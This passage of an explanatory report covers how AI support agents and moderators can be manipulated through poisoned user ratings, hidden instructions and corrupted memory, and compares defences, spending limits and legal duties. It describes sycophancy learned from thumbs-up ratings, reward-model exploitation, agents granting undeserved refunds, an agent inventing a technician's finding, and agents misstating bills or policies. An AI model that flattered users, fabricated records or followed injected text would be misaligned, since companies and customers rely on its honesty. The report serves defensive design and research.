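All these results assume that a provider regularly retrains on users' ratings and that malicious ratings survive its selection process. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test safeguards that commercial systems may have.

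### What Meta did with ratings

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it selects user feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Separate models predicted whether users would, for example, press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

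The researchers found these user-signal models unsuitable for direct optimization. People often gave a thumbs-up to the assistant's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. That would be a problem in a support agent, which should ask for an order number before it acts. People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and compliments, and the model learned to reward flattery. It could also score a reply by the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood instead of the reply's quality.

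Meta therefore used the predicted ratings only as additional scores when it selected training examples. Its models wrote several replies to each message. Meta ranked the replies by their scores and added the best one to the training data if it scored high enough. A malicious group could still affect the ranking, but only among replies that Meta's models had written, and its ratings would compete with the annotators' preferences. This should make an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* much harder, although nobody has tested such an attack on Meta's system.

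Meta's selection process may also unintentionally hinder attackers. It removes messages that closely resemble each other and limits any one character to 3% of the conversations. Meta introduced these rules to get varied data, and the main limits it lists do not include one per user. Meta likewise distrusted ratings because of bias and noise, not attacks.

The annotators' preferences also had limits. For version 12, the reward model based on user traffic preferred the new version 70.7% of the time, while the one based on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, among users who engaged, engagement was 2.9% lower with the new version than with the old one. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. Such a gap might also reveal manipulated ratings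 if the attacker had access to only one of the data sources.

Unlike Meta, OpenAI used thumbs-up data directly as a reward in 2025. In its first statement about the flattering model, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it teaches its models partly through such ratings. Its longer statement does not give the weight of the ratings, how many OpenAI used, or any limit per user account.

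Both companies were describing consumer products. A shop that rents a model for its support agent may have different terms, and it may also do its own training on the conversations. The shop needs to know from its contract whether the provider trains on customers' messages and ratings, and whether other companies' agents learn from the same data.

### Repeated rounds of training

Companies retrain their models many times, which could either correct the effect of malicious ratings or make it worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed a model that repeatedly learns from whichever of its own outputs users select. In the simplest case, where each user chooses from a very large number of outputs, the share *p* of a given output changes in one round to:

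new *p* = *p* × [(1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *m*]

Here *f* is the fraction of malicious users, and *h* and *m* measure how strongly honest and malicious users favour that output compared with the model's average output.

Suppose half of an agent's replies are correct. Honest users favour correct replies three to one, and malicious users favour incorrect ones three to one. If 10% of users are malicious, the share of correct replies still rises after one round, but only to 70% instead of 75%. Once 90% of replies are correct, honest ratings can add less, and a malicious share of 30% is enough to prevent any further gain.

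Wei and Zhang prove that the model still converges on what honest users like if malicious users' preferences rise and fall with theirs. The guarantee fails if the two move in opposite directions, even when real data that no user selected is mixed in.

This result is less reassuring for a support agent than for an image generator, the product researchers often have in mind, because success here means giving honest users what they like. If honest customers like undeserved refunds, the training can work perfectly by that measure and still cost the company money.

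### How one refund becomes a rule

Agents that save notes between conversations can also learn from customers without retraining. The notes may record what the agent did in past cases and how the customer reacted, and software retrieves similar cases when a new request arrives.

For example, an agent may give a full refund for a parcel that the carrier has confirmed as lost. The customer gives five stars, and the software saves a short note that a full refund solved a delivery problem, but the note leaves out the carrier's confirmation. Later, another customer signs for a parcel and finds an accessory missing. The software retrieves the note, the agent wrongly offers a full refund, and the software stores that case as well. The next search then returns two notes that support full refunds for delivery problems.

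In a simulation described in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a service agent handle 100 requests and store its experience. After every ten requests, they tested it on ten separate questions. Its behaviour was stable until request 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A single customer could cause this deliberately, or unintentionally by giving a high rating out of gratitude.

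The mistake can affect other customers only if the agent uses one memory for all of them instead of a separate memory for each.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 108 questions about health, money, customer service and four other subjects. Before each question, the researchers filled the agent's memory with a mix of correct and misleading cases. One of the six customer service risks was the refund error in the example above. Others made the agent too strict, such as by learning from a forum to reject every refund request from people who often return things.

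Each test had three rounds of related questions, and the software saved every answer for use in the next round. In some tests, another LLM played a biased customer who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the percentage of answers in which a judging model found the risky behaviour.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 3, no feedback | Round 3, biased feedback | Biased feedback, with a warning | Biased feedback, with a correction tool |
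|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 59% | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 55% | 80% | 66% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 63% | 77% | 64% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 81% | 89% | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 82% |

Biased feedback raised failure rates by 14 to 25 percentage points for the first three models in the table. Without feedback, repeated use of the memory did not consistently make the models worse. The high failure rates in round 1 come mostly from the misleading cases already in memory. With no memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on only 21% of the round 3 questions.

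These percentages combine all seven subjects, so they don't show how often the agents gave undeserved refunds. The judge also counted an answer as a failure if it omitted a warning, even if no money was lost. All the models are at least a generation old.

A separate set of 83 tests, in which agents used tools such as email, supports the argument less well. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures largely to memory, but Qwen3-32B failed on 89% of the round 3 tasks both with and without memory, and Qwen3-Next-80B did slightly worse without it. For these two models, the tasks themselves were difficult to do safely.

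### Limiting, delaying and undoing the influence

Warnings are the easiest fix, but they work only partly. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat stored cases as references, not rules, and to decide independently. In their constructed cases, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero when agents had no memory.

The correction tool in *MemEvoBench* worked better. It let the agent rewrite a misleading case before answering, so that it would retrieve the corrected version later. In the tests shown in the table, the agent could also search the web, and the researchers did not measure the two abilities separately. A web search can check medical advice, but a shop's agent would need to check a case against the shop's own policy. The models also got worse at spotting misleading cases as the rounds went on.

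If an agent can edit its own memory, a customer might persuade it to replace a correct case with a false one. It would be safer to keep the original of every entry and record which conversation changed it. Staff could then delete everything that came from one customer, or restore last week's memory. Neither study tested restoring an earlier memory.

For ratings, an obvious repair is to limit each user's weight, as Google recommends for spam reports. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, provide some theoretical support. Their method, developed partly at Meta, tries small changes to a model and keeps a change only if most users prefer the result. With *b* such votes, *s* voters in each and *c* corrupted ballots per vote, the probability that the attacker changes the final model is at most:

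b × (2c + 1) ÷ √(2πs)

With 100 votes and a million voters in each, the limit is 12% if one ballot per vote is corrupted. It rises to 84% with ten, which is too high to offer much assurance. With a billion voters in each vote, the limit for ten corrupted ballots is 2.6%. The formula covers any change to the result, including harmless ones, so the real danger may be much smaller. This mathematical limit does not measure how well a cap on ratings would protect a support agent.

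A company can also remove the rater choices that could do the most damage, or reduce their weight, without having to identify the false ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how far each choice between two replies would move the model if somebody had reversed it. This depends on how different the two replies are, not on which one the rater chose, so an attacker cannot hide a choice by reversing it.

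The method discards some honest data, and the company has to estimate how many choices an attacker could reverse. Yang, Xu and Lai tested it on three public datasets and found that removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on influential choices. Their proofs apply to a simplified kind of model. The method also assumes that the attacker reverses existing choices, while the malicious user in *LLM Hypnosis* added new conversations.

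Delaying the use of ratings has the least evidence behind it. If a company waited a few weeks before training on a rating, it could find out whether the refund was justified or whether the account belonged to a fraudster. None of these studies tested a delay, and it would have the drawback of making the training data older. When Nie and colleagues trained one model on messages from users of the latest version and another on older messages, the first produced 10.6% deeper engagement. A support agent may lose less from older data because refund policies change more slowly than casual conversation, but a company would have to measure that.

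Sincere bias needs a different fix because all the ratings are genuine. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each launch and would block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. A shop could similarly test each new version on refund requests that its policy clearly forbids. If the new version grants more of them than the old one, the shop should not launch it, even if its ratings are high.

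## Protections outside the model and how well they work

A company can try to make its model recognise manipulation, or it can assume the model will sometimes fall for it and limit the damage. Most companies will need to do some of both. Microsoft's classifier for Copilot Studio was meant to recognise manipulation, while Salesforce's list of approved web addresses limited what a misled agent could do.

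### Recognising manipulation or limiting its effects

A company can improve recognition of hostile text by training the model to resist it, adding warnings to the model's instructions, or running a separate filter over what the model reads. These measures usually don't require rebuilding the company's other software, and a filter can cover requests that nobody wrote a rule for. Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to mislead two models instead of one.

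Filters also block honest users. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of software patterns for AI agents, lists the risk of false positives as the drawback of scanning inputs. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 daily messages are manipulative, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block about 100 honest messages a day, twice the number of manipulative messages the company receives.

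No filter catches everything, so another protection is to limit what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less. Such limits hold however an attacker words a message, but the agent must refuse legitimate requests its designers did not foresee, or pass them to a person.

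Fixed rules can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that lets an agent send money only to a recipient the user has named. The rule blocks payment of a genuine bill if the payee's details are in an email. It may also let an attacker inflate the amount, because it checks only the recipient. The paper concludes that some security decisions need a language model, but that the model should answer a narrow question and see only structured information, never the attacker's raw text. The paper covers general-purpose agents and excludes those with predefined workflows. A refund is close to a predefined workflow, so a shop's agent can probably rely on fixed rules more than a personal assistant can.

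### A refund in a protected system

Suppose a customer says a 40-dollar lamp arrived broken, and the model proposes a refund. Ordinary software then checks the proposal against facts from the company's own records:

1. **Identity.** The customer has logged in. An order number isn't enough, because other people may have seen it. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems build support agents, includes one whose code makes this distinction explicitly.
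2. **Ownership.** The order belongs to that customer's account.
3. **Amount.** The refund is no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds, and is below the limit for automatic payment.
4. **Destination.** The money goes back to the original payment method.

If the amount is above the limit, an employee decides. The software records the request before it pays, so a retry after a lost connection cannot produce a second refund. It then logs the result and, ideally, holds the payment long enough for someone to cancel it.

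| Protection | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A stranger who knows only a name and an order number | Someone who has taken over the customer's account |
| Ownership check | A refund on somebody else's order | A lie about the customer's own order |
| Amount check | Inflated or repeated refunds | A false claim below the limit |
| Destination check | Money redirected to a new card or gift card | Fraud by the owner of the original card |
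| Human approval | Large refunds with an implausible story | A convincing lie, or a case the employee barely reads |
| Log and delayed payment | Some fraud, if staff notice it in time | Money that has already gone |

None of the first four checks can establish whether the lamp is broken. They also work only if the agent cannot alter the records they use. For example, the TACT-Bench agent that invented a technician's finding about a sofa could have misled software that checked the order record for such a finding. The software should accept a finding only if it came from a technician's account.

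Human approval is a weaker protection than it appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The employee approving an action should see the order and payment history as well as the agent's summary, which may repeat a customer's lie as fact.

Logging a refund doesn't make it reversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive check before the refund because the company may be unable to undo it and may have to arrange compensation instead. It also recommends giving the customer a reference for the action, the policy applied, the current status, and the name of whoever is responsible for a review. These details help an honest customer challenge a wrong refusal.

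### What a payment limit is worth

Suppose a company handles 10,000 contacts a day, 0.5% of them are manipulative, and 30% of those succeed:

10,000 × 0.005 × 0.30 = 15 losses a day

If each successful contact yields at most one refund, a 50-dollar limit on automatic refunds caps the daily loss at 750 dollars, while a 500-dollar limit caps it at 7,500 dollars. With the higher limit, a filter would have to stop 90% of otherwise successful attempts to bring the maximum down to 750 dollars, and the loss would rise again if attackers learned to evade the filter.

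The lower limit takes more staff time. If the company gets 1,000 refund requests a day, 300 of them might exceed 50 dollars and 20 might exceed 500. At three minutes each, reviews would take 15 hours a day with the lower limit and one hour with the higher one. With the lower limit, the company would avoid up to 6,750 dollars in losses, but spend 14 more hours on reviews and make 280 more people wait.

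The limit should apply to each customer's total over some period, because a customer could otherwise divide a large refund into several small ones. These calculations assume that the number of attempts stays the same, but fraudsters who earn less per attempt may try more often or give up.

For personal data, the equivalent of a payment limit is a limit on the number of records an agent can open.

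### Design patterns and CaMeL

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs and apply them to ten case studies, including a furniture shop's support chatbot. They argue from the structure of each system and do not measure attack rates.

In the strictest design for a customer service chatbot, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the results. This chatbot cannot answer requests the developers did not anticipate. In another design, the model turns the customer's request into a database query. The software then deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply, so the message cannot persuade the model to add a discount at that stage.

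CaMeL, a more flexible approach that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write a small program from the user's request before the model sees any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. A hidden instruction in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it might still change the content of a message the program was already going to send.

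In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for hidden instructions, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. This reduction would be modest given CaMeL's guarantees, but AgentDojo may understate it because an agent can plan most of the tasks in full before it starts. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

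*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires a change of plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The table gives results for GPT-4o except where noted.

| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
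|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Meta SecAlign (a version of Llama 3.3) | Training | 55% | 53% | 9% |
| Progent | Changing tool permissions | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plan with later revisions | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

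CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. PIGuard could not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard2 performed well when there was no attack, but when it detected one, it discarded everything the tool had returned, including information the agent needed.

These results are too pessimistic for many support agents. Li and colleagues made every task unpredictable, which is the worst case for a fixed plan, whereas a refund usually follows the same few steps. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which a real shop could use as a protection. With only 60 tasks, each one changes the completion rate by almost two percentage points.

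Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, had the best balance among the defences in the table. A shop using it would still need other limits as a backup, because attackers can keep trying.

### Company policies enforced by software

Other researchers have turned a company's policy into rules that software applies to each tool call. One example, Hashemi Rad and colleagues' Tool-Guard, roughly halved unauthorized actions in TACT-Bench. Newer tests also measure the effect on ordinary service.

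*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which checks proposed actions against rules written in a logic language. The researchers tested it with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated airline and shop customers who were not attackers. FORGE raised task completion from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When it blocked an action, it gave the agent a reason, and the agent could often correct itself. The share of airline tasks that agents completed in all four attempts rose from 58% to 67%, but Gemini's share fell from 76% to 68%.

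The checks themselves typically took less than a millisecond. In both settings, average running time rose by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%.

The table compares stricter and looser rules in the same system, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. In all three rows, the software repeated the user's request after each tool result.

| Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
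| No enforced rules | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| The user requested the action, and its target came from a permitted source | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest rule resembles the principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose. It prevented another 0.3% of attacks compared with the rule in the middle row, but lowered the task completion rate by 29 percentage points. Few businesses would accept that trade-off, though a bank might for its largest transfers.

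In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically that their software applies its written rules correctly. They tested five Qwen models, most of them small, on airline, shop and telecom customer service. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions in 1,390 conversations without the software, and none with it. When refusals came with an explanation, task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9% overall and from 73.9% to 66.0% in the shop. One shop rule was stricter than the actual policy, which may explain part of the shop's drop.

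Explanations helped only modestly. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases when the software explained its refusal, compared with 5.5% when it did not. Many of the refused actions were ones the agent should never have taken, so a low rate is partly desirable. Sankar and colleagues also searched for automatic corrections after the conversations had ended. Of the 88 they found, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method.

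In a separate test with attackers, the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect injection fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so they completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. The telecom results are more informative because those tasks rarely required the agent to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and task completion stayed at about 75%.

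Enforcement helps most when an agent often breaks rules that software can check. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that enforcing an airline policy raised one model's completion rate from 39% to 54%. Enforcement made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. In another test, where the software had to interpret free text to decide whether an action was due, enforcing its judgement made the smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

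### Why good test results can mislead

Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks. Xiang and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security. Meta SecAlign let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo but 9.0% on AgentDyn, and neither test adapted its attacks to the defence.

An ownership check is less exposed to this problem because its result does not depend on how the attacker writes. It can still be wrong or incomplete. The proof for LEANGUARD covers how the software applies the rules, not whether someone translated the company's policy correctly. In *τ^τ-Bench*, one AI-built support agent passed all ten of its builder's tests but failed about two fifths of a hidden set, on parts of the shop's policy that the builder had not tested.

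### Misleading replies and moderation verdicts

Checks on tool calls do not cover what an agent tells a customer. In LEANGUARD's tests of customer service and travel, attacks that did harm only through the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time, down from 41.0%. The agents misstated bills, invented policies, or asked for card details under a pretext. The *Moffatt* case shows that a wrong statement about policy can cost a company money without any tool call. A company can reduce this risk by having ordinary software insert prices and policy terms from approved text, but this makes replies less flexible.

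Ordinary software cannot determine whether a post is a threat or a joke, but it can limit what an LLM moderator's wrong verdict affects. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a separate model call handles each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If a platform did this with posts, an instruction hidden in one could change only the verdict on that post. This would protect other users' posts, but it would not stop evasion, because an author trying to evade moderation only needs to change the verdict on their own post.

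A platform could reduce the harm from evasion by limiting the reach of new accounts until a person has reviewed some of their posts, though honest newcomers would have to wait for a larger audience. It could also send each post for a second check after 1,000 views, so that a scam that passed the model might reach 1,000 people instead of a million. To make wrongful removals reversible, the platform can hide posts instead of deleting them and restore them if an appeal succeeds. The evaluations above tested agents with tools, so they do not show how well these measures would work.

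### What official guidance recommends

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than relying on filters for malicious content, because some risk of prompt injection will remain. If a company cannot tolerate that risk, the task may not suit a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. By that standard, a language model is suitable for answering questions about opening hours but not for account recovery without a separate identity check.

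The NCSC also wants a model to have no more privileges than the people it interacts with, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports. A support chatbot would then have only the privileges of the logged-in customer. If a company also limited the model to the privileges of anyone whose text it reads, an assistant summarizing a stranger's web form would have almost none. That would have prevented ForcedLeak, but staff would need another tool to compare the enquiry with existing customers.

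OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first for LLM applications. Its 2025 list also includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Other entries cover poisoned training data, such as corrupted moderation labels; unsafe handling of model output, as on Lenovo's chat page; and uncontrolled use of computing resources, as when people use a support bot as free AI.

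The US agency NIST has published a concept paper on adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper's examples include generative AI, predictive AI, and single-agent and multi-agent systems. A company could use the resulting sets of controls as a checklist for an AI support agent or moderator, but the concept paper does not bind private businesses.

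### Legal duties

Data protection law applies whether or not an AI model caused the breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Unauthorized changes to personal data count as breaches, as leaks do, so the rules would apply if a hidden instruction made a model replace customers' email addresses. An undeserved refund would not be covered unless it exposed or changed someone's personal data.

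The company must also estimate how many people the breach affected, which is difficult without a log of the records its agent opened. If a supplier runs the agent on the company's behalf, the supplier must tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

Every US state has a breach notification law, but the laws define personal information differently, and many cover only specific types, such as Social Security numbers, financial account details or login credentials. A leak of names and purchases may therefore require notification in the EU but not in some US states.

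Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or access to essential public services. An ordinary shop's support agent and a social platform's moderator normally fall outside that category, though a bank's agent would be included if it assessed customers' creditworthiness. The Act separately requires that people know they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, and that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them against attacks.

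The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to moderation. Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, and their assessments must consider intentional manipulation of the service. All but the smallest platforms must also have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and may not make those decisions solely by automated means. A platform can still use a model to prepare the decisions, and the Act does not specify how long a person must spend on each one.
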